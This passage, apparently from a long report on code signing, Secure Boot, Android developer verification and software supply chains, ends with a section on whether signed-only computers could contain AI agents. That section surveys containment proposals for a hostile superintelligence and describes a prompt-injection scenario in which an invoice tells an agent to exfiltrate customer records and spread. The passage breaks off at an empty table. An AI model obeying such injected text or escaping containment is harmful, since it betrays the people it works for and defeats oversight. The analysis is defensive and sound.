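- It covers products that people normally use for personal or household purposes, so equipment made for businesses is exempt.
- It doesn't apply if nobody, including the manufacturer, can change the software after sale.
- The manufacturer need not support or update a modified version, and a network can refuse one that harms the network or breaks its communication rules.

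The GPLv3 clause binds only those who distribute the software. A bank that rejects modified phones doesn't distribute the phones' software, so GPLv3 doesn't protect their owners from attestation.

It also doesn't apply to Linux itself, where the argument began, because its creator, Linus Torvalds, kept the kernel on version 2. In January 2006, when the new licence was still a draft, he wrote that it was "insane to require people to make their private signing keys available". In December 2025 a Californian court ruled that version 2 did not require the television maker Vizio to ensure that its sets kept working properly after an owner installed modified software.

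Companies that want to lock their devices can avoid GPLv3 programs. Apple, for example, kept shipping a 2006 version of the command-line program bash for years after newer versions moved to GPLv3, and in 2019 it made a different program the default on Macs. The clause probably changed manufacturers' choice of software more than it opened up their products.

Even version 2 of the GPL can conflict with a locked platform. In January 2011 Apple removed the video player VLC from its App Store after one of VLC's developers complained that the store's terms restricted users in ways the GPL forbids. VLC returned in 2013, after its developers had put the iPhone version under an additional licence.

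### Linux and Secure Boot

In September 2011 Matthew Garrett, then at the Linux company Red Hat, warned that PCs certified for Windows 8 might be unable to run Linux. Microsoft planned to require manufacturers to turn on Secure Boot. A PC that came with only Microsoft's and the manufacturer's keys would reject every Linux bootloader, and the requirements Garrett had seen didn't require manufacturers to let users turn Secure Boot off.

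Microsoft replied that manufacturers could decide which keys to include and whether owners could turn Secure Boot off. This didn't reassure the critics, because manufacturers had little commercial reason to do extra work for Linux users. Tens of thousands of people signed a Free Software Foundation petition against the threat.

Linux developers could have asked manufacturers to install a Linux key, but no organisation represented all distributions or could have managed such a key. Red Hat was large enough to ask for its own key, but Garrett argued that this would have given it an unfair advantage over smaller distributions, which couldn't have persuaded every manufacturer to install theirs.

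The eventual compromise had two main parts. Microsoft's final certification rules required ordinary Intel-type PCs to let owners turn off Secure Boot and replace its keys. In 2012 the Fedora distribution announced that it would pay a one-off $99 fee to have Microsoft sign its first-stage bootloader, the program that became shim.

SUSE, another Linux company, then suggested a way for owners to approve software without replacing the firmware's keys. Shim keeps a second list, of keys that belong to the machine's owner. Someone who wants to run a modified kernel uses it like this:

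1. They create a key pair and sign the kernel with the private key.
2. They ask shim to add the public key to the list, and choose a temporary password.
3. They restart the PC. Before Linux loads, shim displays a screen where they confirm the request and enter the password.
4. Shim now accepts any kernel signed with that key.

Malware can make the request in step 2, but it can't press the keys at the screen in step 3. The owner can again change the kernel in practice, and Secure Boot still blocks other people's changes.

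GPLv3 complicated the compromise. GRUB, the bootloader that most distributions use after shim, uses that licence. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, worried that it might have to disclose its private key if a manufacturer sold an Ubuntu PC on which owners couldn't turn off Secure Boot. In June 2012 it planned to replace GRUB. The Free Software Foundation said that any such duty would fall on the manufacturer, and Canonical went back to GRUB in September. Microsoft won't sign GPLv3 code, but it can sign shim, which has a permissive licence.

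On Windows 8 tablets and PCs with Arm processors, Microsoft instead required manufacturers to prevent owners from turning off Secure Boot, so the first Surface tablet could run only Windows. What the petitioners feared did happen, but on machines that few people bought.

Linux distributions still depend on Microsoft for signatures. With Windows 10, in 2015, Microsoft stopped requiring manufacturers to let users turn Secure Boot off, though most still do. In August 2024 a Windows update raised the minimum generation number for shim, and some PCs with both Windows and Linux installed could no longer start Linux. Microsoft had meant to exclude such PCs from the change, and did not release a permanent fix until May 2025. Microsoft is not publicly known to have refused a signature in order to harm a Linux distribution. But the arrangement works because Microsoft chose to allow it, and the GPL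 does not oblige Microsoft to continue.

### Android's identity check

On 25 August 2025 Google announced that certified Android devices would accept only apps registered by developers with a verified identity. *Android Developer Verification Discourse* notes that developers on Google Play had faced the same identity rules since July 2023. The change would extend them to apps from any source, including a developer's own website.

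A developer with a full account pays Google $25 once, accepts its terms and uploads a government identity document. An organisation must also show that it controls its website. The developer then registers each app's package name, a unique identifier such as org.example.weather, together with the fingerprint of the key that signs the app. For an existing app, Google's *Register on Android Developer Console* describes a further test, in which the developer inserts into a copy of the app a short piece of text that Google supplies, signs that copy with the private key and uploads it.

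Registration opened to everyone in March 2026. Google (2026) says that in June it began automatically installing the registration-checking service on most Android devices. Enforcement began on 30 September with seven large stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Pogorelec reported that the worldwide rollout from January 2027 will start with the same stores and later reach open-source collections.

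Developers who don't want a full account, and people who want to install their apps, have other routes:

| Route | What the developer does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Full account | Pays the fee, proves their identity and registers each app | Installs the app as before |
| Limited account, for students and hobbyists | Registers each app, with no fee or identity document | Accepts an invitation; the developer can share apps with at most 50 devices |
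| Advanced flow | Nothing | Changes a setting once, with a 24-hour wait |
| Android Debug Bridge (adb), a tool for developers | Nothing | Connects the phone to a computer and installs the app with a command; no wait |

The advanced flow is the main concession to people who install apps from unregistered developers. The user:

1. turns on the phone's developer mode, which takes seven taps on the build number in the settings;
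2. switches on the option for unverified apps and confirms that nobody is coaching them;
3. enters the phone's PIN and restarts it;
4. waits 24 hours, then confirms their identity again with a PIN, fingerprint or face;
5. allows unverified apps for seven days or indefinitely.

After that, the phone shows a warning before each such app, and the user can tap "Install anyway".

Google explained that the restart ends any phone call or remote connection a scammer might be using to direct the victim, and that the wait gives the victim time to think or ask for help. It cited a Global Anti-Scam Alliance survey in which 57% of adults had experienced a scam in the past year, with worldwide losses of $442 billion. Those figures cover all scams, including many that don't involve installing an app, so they don't show how much money the wait will save. The design is still sensible, because it delays an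 experienced user by only one day, once per phone, and forces a scammer to keep a frightened person convinced overnight.

Keep Android Open, a campaign against the new rules, objects that Google delivers the advanced flow through Google Play Services rather than as part of Android. Google could therefore restrict or remove the flow without updating the operating system or asking anyone. The campaign's claim that all apps from unregistered developers "will be blocked" is overstated, since users can still install them through the flow or adb. But the campaign is right that Google can end both exceptions whenever it wants.

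The rule doesn't apply to versions of Android without Google's services. LineageOS, the basis of many such versions, omits them, so its developers have nothing to change. Holwerda (2026), in *LineageOS and Android's upcoming developer verification*, quoted their view that fraud is a real problem and that restricting developers is "a convenient side effect" of Google's solution. Phone owners can switch to one of these versions if the phone allows it, but they may lose the apps that depend on Play Integrity.

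### Why F-Droid can't simply register

F-Droid is a small, volunteer-run store for open-source Android apps. It had a little over 3,000 apps in 2025, according to Android Authority's *Google's new rules could wipe out sideloading and alternative app stores* (2025). Its team inspects each app's source code for advertising, tracking and anything that isn't open source, then compiles the app on F-Droid's own servers. F-Droid normally signs the result with its own key. If its build exactly matches the developer's, it can distribute the app with the developer's signature instead.

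This lets users know that the app came from the published source. But the same app can then circulate under one package name with two different keys, and under Google's system each name is supposed to have an owner. When several developers use the same name, Google gives priority to the one whose key accounts for more than half of known installs. If no key does, any developer whose key accounts for at least 50 installs can register the name.

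Suppose an app has 1,000 installs signed by its developer, mostly through Google Play, and 100 signed by F-Droid. The developer has priority, and F-Droid has to rename its version or ask for an exception. If the numbers are reversed, F-Droid has priority, and the developer needs permission to use the name they invented. F-Droid refuses to register names on those terms, because doing so would "seize exclusive distribution rights" to other people's apps. It also says it can't make independent developers register themselves.

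Moving every app to its developer's key would avoid the clash of names, but Android would then refuse to update the copies people already have. F-Droid's *Android Developer Vindication* (2026) includes two examples from that summer. The developer of a call recorder switched from F-Droid's key to their own. The developer of evcc, an app for charging cars with solar power, had to switch from their own key to F-Droid's after many failed attempts to make the two builds match. In both cases existing users had to uninstall and reinstall the app, which normally deletes any data they haven't backed up.

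Google has made some of the work easier by offering an automated registration service that a store can use on a developer's behalf, and by publishing instructions for developers whose apps are in open-source collections. In both cases, the developer still needs an account. Users would need the advanced flow to install an app whose author has lost interest, died or objects to registration.

### The argument over anonymity and control

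Some developers have good reason to hide their names, such as those who write tools for dissidents. TechSpot's *Google confirms new Android rules will significantly restrict app sideloading* reported that Google had acknowledged this and promised not to publish developers' details. The promise protects developers from the public, but not from a government that can order Google to hand over the records. A limited account requires no identity document, but its limit of 50 devices is far too low for a protest movement.

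Governments can also demand that Google block an app. In September 2021, Google and Apple removed a voting app made by supporters of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny from their stores in Russia after threats from the authorities. Sideloading gave Android users another way to get such apps. If the developer has to register, the same government could press Google to cancel the registration, and new users would then need the advanced flow or a computer to install the app.

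F-Droid's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Malware* (July 2026) is strongest on Google's contract with developers. The contract lets Google end a developer's access for distributing "malware" but doesn't define the word. F-Droid fears that Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, will one day apply the term to ad blockers, which it already keeps out of Google Play. F-Droid had no example of Google using the clause this way. F-Droid also calls the checking service a virus, but this is rhetoric, because the service doesn't infect other programs.

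F-Droid also argued that the rule adds little protection. Android's built-in scanner, Play Protect, can already disable known malware wherever it came from, and Google Play has repeatedly carried malware from developers it had identified. F-Droid said registration only slows down people who have already been caught, since they have to create or buy another account. Slowing them down is still useful, because the scanner can't disable a new malicious app until somebody recognises it. F-Droid's most interesting alternative was to let users choose which organisations, such as Google or F-Droid itself, vouch for apps.

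In February 2026 F-Droid and other groups sent Google an open letter. The signatories complained that Google was extending its control into channels where it had "no legitimate operational role", according to TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google*. CADE's *Civil society groups oppose Google's planned mandatory developer registration for Android* reported that they asked Google to drop mandatory registration for apps outside its store and to work with developers on other security improvements. By July the letter had more than 70 signatories, including the Free Software Foundation and the Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing. In *SFC signs open letter to Keep Android Open*, the Software Freedom Conservancy argued that people need to be able to install free software to keep their devices running.

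EFF suspected a commercial motive. Google announced the rule while it was fighting a court order, won by the games company Epic, that required it to stop penalising developers who used competing stores. Through registration, Google would learn which apps were being developed, who was developing them and how they reached users. The timing gives the suspicion some support but doesn't prove that the concern about fraud is a pretext. Google's evidence that most fraudulent apps come from outside its store supports its stated reason.

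Google has consistently replied that sideloading will continue and that developers can still use any store. Since the first announcement, it has made concessions by adding the advanced flow after objections from experienced users, raising the limit for hobbyists' apps from 20 devices to 50, and narrowing the first stage to seven stores. It still hasn't accepted the letter's main demand.

Each side has overstated its support. Google points out that registered apps account for over 99% of installs. But Google registered most Google Play apps automatically, and thousands of small apps with few users each barely affect a figure based on installs. Opponents can cite a poll reported by Keverenge, in which 82% of respondents thought the advanced flow was overkill or made Android less open. The respondents were readers of a site for Android enthusiasts, who aren't the people most likely to fall for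 a fake banking app.

### F-Droid since September

F-Droid warned in 2025 that the rule would "end the F-Droid project" as people knew it. So far it has been able to carry on in all four countries, because it isn't one of the seven stores in the first stage. Mehta (2026) reported in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* that F-Droid's developers had rewritten the app from scratch to make it easier to maintain, with better search and a simpler way to update apps. They released version 2.0 around the time enforcement began, and Rudra (2026), in *F-Droid's New App Shows it Isn't Going Anywhere*, called it the largest update in the store's history.

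The main test will come during 2027, when the rule extends to every source. People who already use F-Droid will probably accept a one-day wait. New users are a bigger concern because many may give up before installing their first app. If 1,000 people a month try F-Droid and 60% don't return after the wait, it gains 400 users instead of 1,000, even without a ban from Google.

Meanwhile, Google will make some competing app stores more convenient. Slashdot's *Google Begins Certifying Registered App Stores For Android* (2026) quotes a report on a programme that was due to start on 1 December in dozens of countries, mostly outside the United States and Europe. Approved stores can install an app with one tap and update it in the background, at first only on phones with the newest version of Android 17. Each store must pay $10,000 a year, meet Google's security and content rules, and upload copies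 of all its apps. A phone manufacturer can easily afford the fee, but it is a lot for volunteers who give their apps away.

### What signing costs a small project

Android's $25 is one of the lower prices. Typical costs for a small developer are:

| Platform | Usual cost | Complications |
|---|---|---|
| Android | $25 once for a full account | Identity check; registration of each app |
| iPhone and Mac | $99 a year | Apple can withdraw the certificate |
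| Windows applications | Often $200 to $500 a year | Identity check; the private key must stay in secure hardware |
| Linux distributions | Nothing | A volunteer has to accept and maintain the package, and the distribution signs it |

A project that supports Android, Macs and Windows, and pays $300 a year for its Windows certificate, will spend $2,020 over five years: $25 for Android, $495 for Apple and $1,500 for Windows. A volunteer with no income from the program may decide not to sign it.

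Microsoft's signing service is cheaper, at about $10 a month, but it isn't open to developers in every country. The SignPath Foundation signs qualifying open-source programs for free, but users see "SignPath Foundation" as the publisher.

Signing certificates certify legal identities, which many open-source projects don't have, and this can be a bigger obstacle than price. In March 2019 Don Ho, who develops the free text editor Notepad++, released a version without a signature. His previous certificate, donated by a certificate authority, had expired. Ho spent hours looking for an affordable replacement and couldn't get one in the program's name, because no company called Notepad++ existed.

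Developers often don't sign their software even when it's free to do so. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer et al., 2024) measured signing in registries, the online collections from which programmers download ready-made components. On Maven Central, a Java registry that requires signatures, about 95% of files had one. The figure was under 2% on the Python Package Index (PyPI), Docker Hub, which distributes packaged server software, and Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, all of which left the choice to developers. Well-known attacks on software suppliers had little visible effect on how many people signed, while a registry's own rules mattered much more.

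Many of the signatures that volunteers did make were useless. When PyPI stopped accepting signatures made with the encryption program PGP in May 2023, its maintainers said that developers had uploaded about 50,000 in the previous three years, using 1,069 keys. Only 36% of those keys could be used for a meaningful check. Most of the others were missing from the main public directories or had problems such as expiry.

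PyPI later adopted Sigstore, a free service that lets developers sign files without looking after a long-term key. The most common tool for publishing to PyPI now signs files by default, so most developers who use the new kind of signature didn't have to decide to. About 17% of uploads carried one in 2025.

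## Can a computer refuse intruders' programs but accept its owner's?

Malware running under the owner's account can issue the same commands as the owner, so a rule that simply lets the owner make exceptions lets malware make them too. Designs that try to protect owners without shutting them out therefore require the owner to approve exceptions in a way that malware can't, such as by pressing a button while the machine starts. Other designs leave the signer in control of which programs run but make it hard to misuse a signature in secret.

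### Keys that the owner holds

The most direct method is for owners to install their own Secure Boot keys. Clearing the platform key in the firmware settings puts the firmware into a setup mode where it accepts new keys without a signature. Once the owner installs a new platform key, the firmware accepts only changes whose signatures trace back to it. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes this as an alternative to relying on Microsoft's decisions, though it says most owners find those decisions good enough.

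Replacing the keys can make a PC safer. Some manufacturers shipped PCs with test keys meant only for development, and outsiders had got hold of the private halves of some of those keys. An owner who installs a new platform key no longer depends on the manufacturer's key.

Installing the owner's own keys can also go badly wrong. Arch Linux's *SBCTL(8)*, the manual for a popular Linux tool that does this, warns that some devices check their add-on firmware against Microsoft's certificates and may never start again without them. It recommends keeping those certificates alongside the owner's. Rod's Books' *Managing EFI Boot Loaders for Linux* notes that an owner who stops using shim but trusts a distribution's key directly also loses shim's generation-number check, so the PC may accept old bootloaders with known flaws.

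Linux machine-owner keys avoid most of this work because shim keeps them in a separate list. Ubuntu creates such a key automatically when a PC needs drivers from outside the distribution, then uses it to sign each driver it builds. It stores the private key on the disk, where any program with root (full administrator) rights can read it. Ubuntu's *UEFI Secure Boot* acknowledges that this "effectively eliminates the security boundary between root and kernel mode". An intruder with root rights could sign a malicious driver. Shim limits the damage by rejecting bootloaders and kernels signed with these automatic keys. Keeping the key on a USB stick would be safer, but the owner would have to plug it in whenever an update rebuilt a driver.

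On some Android phones, the owner can unlock the bootloader, install a different operating system along with the public key that verifies it, and lock the bootloader again. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Device state*, unlocking and locking each erase the owner's data, and the phone should accept a new key only after physical confirmation. Once relocked, the phone starts only systems signed with the manufacturer's key or the owner's, and it shows a warning at every start so that nobody can pass off an altered phone as an ordinary one.

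Google's Pixel phones let owners add a key for verifying the operating system at startup, and GrapheneOS relies on this feature. The added key is normally GrapheneOS's, so most owners who add one are choosing a different signer rather than signing software themselves. Manufacturers don't have to offer the option.

Windows lets an organisation approve its own drivers through a policy signed with one of the PC's own Secure Boot keys. Windows 10 had a similar feature, but Chappell, in *Licensed Driver Signing in Windows 10*, found that it normally worked only in specially licensed editions. According to Microsoft's *Custom kernel signers*, the signed policy works in every edition of Windows 11 except Home.

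An individual could therefore use it, but would have to turn off Secure Boot, install new keys, turn Secure Boot back on, sign the policy and reset Windows. If they later delete the policy without a signed replacement, Windows won't start. Microsoft says the "high-friction enrollment process is intentional", to prevent misuse on consumer devices.

### Owner override

An owner's key controls what a machine runs but not what the machine reports to others. In 2002 Seth Schoen, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's staff technologist, began working on a way for owners to control those reports too. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) recounts that trusted computing developers had asked how to redesign the technology so that it mainly helped users trust their own computers.

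In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen proposed letting an owner who is physically at the machine have the TPM sign any register values they choose. In the toy example of measured boot, a clean laptop's register ended at 94 and an altered one's at 23. The owner of the altered laptop could have the TPM sign 94 instead of 23.

Malware couldn't use the owner's override, because that requires being physically present at the computer. Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, argued that attestation would therefore still reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge. Suppose 10,000 people bank online, malware has altered the startup software on 100 of their PCs, and another 200 people have altered theirs on purpose. Ordinary attestation flags all 300 PCs. If the 200 use the override to hide their changes, attestation flags only the 100 infected PCs.

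This works only if the override is narrow. If an owner sets the TPM to always report 94, it will still report 94 after malware arrives. A safer version would report 94 only while the register actually held 23, so any further change would show. Schoen's articles don't discuss this.

Schoen accepted that the override had drawbacks. With it, game companies couldn't use attestation to catch cheats, nobody could safely send private calculations to a stranger's computer, and it would be difficult to protect people from their own mistakes. An employer could still check its staff's laptops, because it owns them and would keep the override to itself.

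A blog post, *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), objected that letting owners override attestation was like fixing certificates "by allowing anyone to forge them". If owners could make attestations false, the parties relying on them would learn nothing, and it would be simpler to remove attestation altogether. The post also argued that reliable attestation would make new services possible, so critics shouldn't assume that the same services would exist without it. It blamed document lock-in mainly on sealed storage, which encrypts a file so that only one program on one machine can open it, and said the override wouldn't change that.

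The objection is overstated when the owner and the relying party want the same thing. A bank, for example, could still learn whether malware had altered a customer's PC. But the objection is correct if the relying party needs protection from the owner. The clearest case is a cloud server, which the cloud provider owns. With an override, the provider could falsely report that a customer's data was inside a protected virtual machine, which would defeat the purpose of confidential computing.

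Schoen reported in 2003 that the companies developing the TPM had resisted the idea, and TPMs still have no such feature.

### A true report that more people accept

GrapheneOS asks only that app developers accept its signing keys through Android's hardware attestation. Its *Attestation compatibility guide* explains how to do this without letting anyone falsify a report. GrapheneOS publishes a signed list of the keys' fingerprints, one for each phone model, and leaves out models that no longer get proper security updates.

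The report also includes the date of the system's security updates, so the bank could refuse an outdated phone from any manufacturer. An app can also store a phone's hardware key and check for the same key next time, which makes an attestation key stolen from another phone much less useful.

This would help most people who use a well-known alternative system, but it would do little for somebody who compiles and signs a private version of Android, because no bank will recognise that key. The bank still decides which systems to accept, and an owner it refuses can only try to change its mind or switch banks.

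### Signing in public

An ordinary signature leaves no public record, so if a thief signs one malicious file with a stolen key and sends it to one person, the publisher may never find out. Sigstore, which Google, Red Hat and Purdue University launched in 2021, records developers' signatures in a public log.

With Sigstore, a developer signs in through an existing account, such as one from Google or GitHub. The signing tool creates a new key pair, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that links the public key to the account. The tool signs the program, records the signature in a public log and deletes the private key. There is no long-term key to steal, although a thief can still take over the account.

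The log has to be hard to alter, so Sigstore arranges its entries in a tree of hashes. The toy hash used earlier joined a pair of two-digit numbers and kept the remainder after division by 97. Suppose a log has four entries with the hashes 12, 35, 60 and 08. The first pair gives 71 (from 1235) and the second gives 91 (from 6008). Hashing these results together gives 13 (from 7191), which represents the whole log.

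To prove that 60 is in the log, the operator supplies only 08 and 71. Anyone can then recalculate 91 and 13. If the operator changes the 60 to 61, the final value becomes 16. Doubling the number of entries adds only one number to the proof, so a log with a billion entries needs a proof of about 30 numbers.

Suppose a developer publishes a photo editor this way, and an attacker takes over the developer's account to infect one journalist:

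1. The attacker signs in as the developer, gets a ten-minute certificate and signs a malicious version.
2. The journalist's computer accepts updates only with proof that the signature is in the log, so the attacker has to record it there.
3. The new entry shows the file's hash, the developer's identity and the time, and anyone can read it.
4. A program that watches the log for the developer's name reports a release that the developer didn't make.
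5. The developer recovers the account and warns users to reject that hash.

By then the journalist may already have run the file, because the log detects misuse but doesn't prevent it. Detection also depends on somebody monitoring the log. A dishonest log operator could show the journalist a log that contains the entry and everyone else one that doesn't, but the two logs would have different final values, so independent observers can catch this by comparing the values they receive.

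Anyone with an account can use Sigstore, so a user who changes a line of the editor can sign the new version too. Each computer's owner then decides which identities to accept. Sigstore is harder to use for developers who need anonymity, because its log can permanently publish the email address of anyone who signs by hand, and these developers depend on a large company for the account.

### Rebuilding a program from its source

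The log wouldn't expose an attacker who had broken into the developer's build server. The malicious version would appear under the right name on the day of a planned release, and the developer would see nothing odd.

A reproducible build can reveal whether something changed a program between its source and its signature. The developer removes everything that makes two builds of the same source differ, such as dates, folder names and the order in which the compiler reads files. Anyone can then compile the published source and check whether the hash of the result matches the one in the log. Debian, a large Linux distribution, can rebuild more than 90% of its packages identically in tests, and Tor Browser and many F-Droid apps are also reproducible.

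This comparison would have exposed the tampering with SolarWinds' Orion, but Orion is closed-source, so only SolarWinds or somebody else with access to its code could have made it.

Rebuilding doesn't help if the malicious code is in the source that everyone uses. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long, and traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a compression tool included in most Linux distributions. One of its maintainers, who had spent about two years earning trust within the project, had hidden it in the official release files. Anyone who rebuilt xz from those files would have reproduced the backdoor.

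Ken Thompson's doctored compiler would also pass. David A. Wheeler developed a check for this, called diverse double-compiling, which needs a second compiler from an unrelated source:

1. Use the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, although its bytes will differ.
2. Use that result to compile the same source code again.
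3. Compare the new compiler with the suspect one. If the suspect compiler is honest and its builds are reproducible, the two are identical. If it adds a hidden password, they differ.

An attacker could defeat the check only by putting the same trick in both compilers.

### What the law has opened

Since March 2024 the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to let people install apps from outside its own store. The Act lets Apple take measures to protect the phone's integrity if they are strictly necessary and proportionate. Apple relies on this provision to check every app with automated scans and human reviewers before signing it. Apple calls this check notarisation, and applies fewer rules in it than in the review for its own store.

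Some apps that Apple's store bans have reached iPhones as a result. In February 2025 a rival store, AltStore PAL, began offering a pornography app that Apple had notarised while publicly objecting to it. But in June 2024 Apple refused to notarise UTM SE, which imitates older computers so that people can run other operating systems on an iPhone. It reversed that decision the following month, but the refusal showed that Apple could still use notarisation to block harmless software.

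The Act lets people choose which app store they use, but not who signs the apps. This restriction prevents a criminal who opens an app store from using it to distribute whatever they like.

### When an attacker uses the exception

The strongest objection to all exceptions is that attackers will use them. In February 2026 Microsoft promised that users could exempt apps from its planned signed-only mode for Windows. Förster, in *User control is also the wrong way for Windows*, replied that attackers who had compromised a PC could, in principle, define exemptions too. Whether they can depends on what the exception requires:

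| Exception | What it requires | Could malware make it alone? | Could a scammer talk the owner through it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off Windows' 2026 driver rule | An administrator's command and a restart | Probably, with administrator rights | Yes |
| Adding a Linux machine-owner key | Confirmation on a screen that appears before Linux loads | Not normally | Yes, with patience |
| Lowering a Mac's startup security | Holding down the power button as the Mac starts | No | Yes, with patience |
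| Android's advanced flow | A PIN, a restart and a day's wait | Not without the PIN | Only if the victim stays convinced overnight |
| Unlocking an Android phone's bootloader | Confirmation with the phone's buttons; erases the data | No | Yes, but it erases the data the scammer may want |

Physical presence is a good defence against malware, which is why shim requires it for new keys. Apple gives the same reason for making people hold down a Mac's power button. Windows has moved away from this approach with its 2026 driver rule, which administrators can now remove without turning off Secure Boot. That is easier for them and probably for an intruder with their rights.

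The confirmation screen fails if malware is already running before it appears. BlackLotus, the kit that exploited an old Windows bootloader, bypassed the screen this way. Microsoft found that it then added its own machine-owner key, so the PC accepted the malware at every later start. Help Net Security's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit disables Windows security mechanisms* noted that revoking the old bootloader would not remove an existing infection, and that removing the key still required a person at the PC.

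Requiring physical presence is also inconvenient for servers, which often have no screen. In the forum thread *Key enroll on headless machine*, someone described having to move a server and connect a keyboard and monitor to approve a key. They had ordered a device that relays the keyboard and screen over a network, which would let them approve keys remotely but would also let an intruder who got into the device do the same.

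None of this stops a phone scammer, because the victim is at the computer and can press every button. The best defence is to make overriding the block slow or unfamiliar, and Apple has done this in stages. People could once open a blocked Mac app by holding the Control key as they clicked it. iDownloadBlog noted that malware had begun to include instructions for victims to do this. Apple removed the shortcut in 2024, and MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Makes It Harder to Override Gatekeeper Security* (2024) reported that users would have to approve the app in the system settings instead.

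Scammers can also avoid the blocked app by persuading people to paste a command into Terminal, the Mac's command-line program. Such scams, known as ClickFix, often pretend to fix a fault on a website. The security company ESET found that they rose by more than 500% across all systems in the first half of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning*.

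In macOS 26.4, Apple added a warning about pasting commands into Terminal. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* says the warning appears for people who don't regularly use Terminal, and lets them paste the command anyway. Experienced users are therefore almost unaffected, and the people most likely to be fooled get a chance to stop. But a caller who has already persuaded someone to open Terminal can probably persuade them to click past the warning too, so Android's day-long wait is a stronger defence.

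## Would signed-only computers contain autonomous AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions on a computer, such as running commands, with little or no human direction. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights. A program called a model runner loads the weights and computes the model's replies. Another program, the scaffold, gives the model its task, carries out the commands in its replies and returns the results. A signed-only policy can check the runner and the scaffold because they are ordinary programs, but the operating system treats the weights, the task and the commands as data.

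A signed-only policy can stop an agent from starting an unapproved program, but the agent can still do a great deal of harm with approved ones. Several writers have proposed containing dangerous AI by controlling what computers run, and some of their proposals go well beyond requiring signatures.

### Admitting only known software

In *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) assumed a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, that could rewrite any software and steal any encryption key within its reach. Such an AI could remove safety features from its own code, so they wanted to put the protection outside it. Every device would have an off-switch for AI, and "watchdogs" physically separate from the main processor and operating system would handle security. An AI could keep a backup in a special shelter, so switching it off would not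 have to be permanent.

Erland Wittkotter has since described how the watchdogs would screen software. They would sit between the processor and the computer's storage and network connections, hash every program file and script, and look up each hash. They would accept software that its developer had registered or that was widely known to belong to a genuine product, and reject and report everything else.

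A separate checker would improve on one inside the kernel, because an intruder who took over the kernel couldn't switch it off. But Wittkotter was too optimistic in also expecting it to make flaws in approved software harmless by detecting or rejecting any attempt to exploit them. Return-oriented programming builds an attack from code that the checker has already accepted.

*Environments for killing AIs* (2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a group of AIs that have agreed not to improve themselves too quickly and need a way to stop any member that cheats. It proposes treating every AI as rogue unless it can prove that others can monitor it fully. A program called the Monitor would read the AI's code, and the AI would have to develop slowly enough for the Monitor to keep up. The AI would run mostly on computers that others could switch off. Another program, the Watcher, would look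 for AIs hiding elsewhere, mainly on the million or so local networks big enough to be useful to them.

Later in the series, the author adds a Gateway to control a shared pool of computers. It would launch a program, identified by its hash, only after every member of the group had signed their agreement. A temporary program called the Sheriff would receive extra computing power to deal with a rogue. The author recognises that people and AIs would have to trust these programs with enormous power, and asks who would oversee them.

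### Code that carries a proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro proposed hardware that runs only software with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification. They built on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in a 1998 thesis. In Necula's scheme, the recipient states a rule that programs must obey, the author supplies a program with a proof that it does, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program.

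Suppose a program copies a message into a space for 100 characters, numbered 0 to 99, and the recipient requires proof that it never writes outside that space. The program keeps a counter, i, which starts at 0. It stops if i has reached 100 or the message has ended. Otherwise it writes the next character at position i, adds 1 to i and repeats. The proof has three lines:

1. The counter starts at 0 and only increases, so it is never below 0.
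2. The program writes only when i is less than 100.
3. The counter is a whole number, so every write falls between 0 and 99.

The proof checker confirms that each line of the proof follows from the program or from earlier lines. If someone changes the limit in the program from 100 to 101, the second line no longer follows, and the checker rejects the program. A signature check would accept the faulty version if an approved publisher had signed it. It would also reject the correct version from an unknown author, which the proof checker would accept.

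Cohen's theorem doesn't rule out requiring a proof with each program, because the checker never has to judge an arbitrary program. The program's author has to find the proof, and the checker rejects any program without one, even if the program is harmless. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard. Tegmark and Omohundro pointed to a proof checker only 300 lines long.

*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, a blog post by a former student of Necula's, applies the idea to AI agents that exchange skills, meaning code or instructions for particular tasks. Unlike a signature, a proof can protect the recipient of a skill even if its author is malicious, has been hacked or has made an honest mistake. It can also protect against faults that a compiler introduces, if the compiler translates the proof along with the program so that the recipient can check the finished machine code.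 To pass that check, Ken Thompson's doctored compiler would have had to produce a proof that the secret password it inserted didn't exist.

However, a proof that a program follows a rule is only as useful as the rule. Programmers can write precise rules about which parts of memory a program may use or which mathematical function it should compute, but nobody knows how to write a precise rule against deceiving people or helping a criminal. A proof about hardware also applies only to a mathematical model of that hardware, and the model may leave out attacks like the one in which researchers used circuit boards to forge attestations.

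In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that AI could not yet write and verify programs on the scale their scheme needed. AI has since become much better at producing machine-checked proofs, so that obstacle is smaller. A bigger obstacle is that today's agents are built on neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expected that the powerful AI systems deployed under their scheme would generally not be neural networks. Other software would have to extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Until somebody can do that, a computer that strictly enforced their rule would not run present-day language models.

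They also suggested a less drastic version, in which the model remains unverified but must supply a proof for each action it recommends. An agent proposing to change a company's firewall, for example, might have to prove that the new settings still kept the customer database off the internet. This could work for actions with a clear rule, but much of what people ask agents to do has no such rule.

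### Four actions on a signed-only laptop

Suppose an office laptop runs only programs from a short list of publishers. One of the approved programs is an AI agent, whose 20-gigabyte model is stored on the laptop. An employee asks the agent to sort some invoices. One invoice contains hidden text telling it to collect customer records, send them to a stranger and spread to other machines. This kind of attack is called prompt injection, and it works because language models don't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from text in the documents they read. The agent now tries four things:

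| Action | Which check sees it | Result |
|---|---|---|
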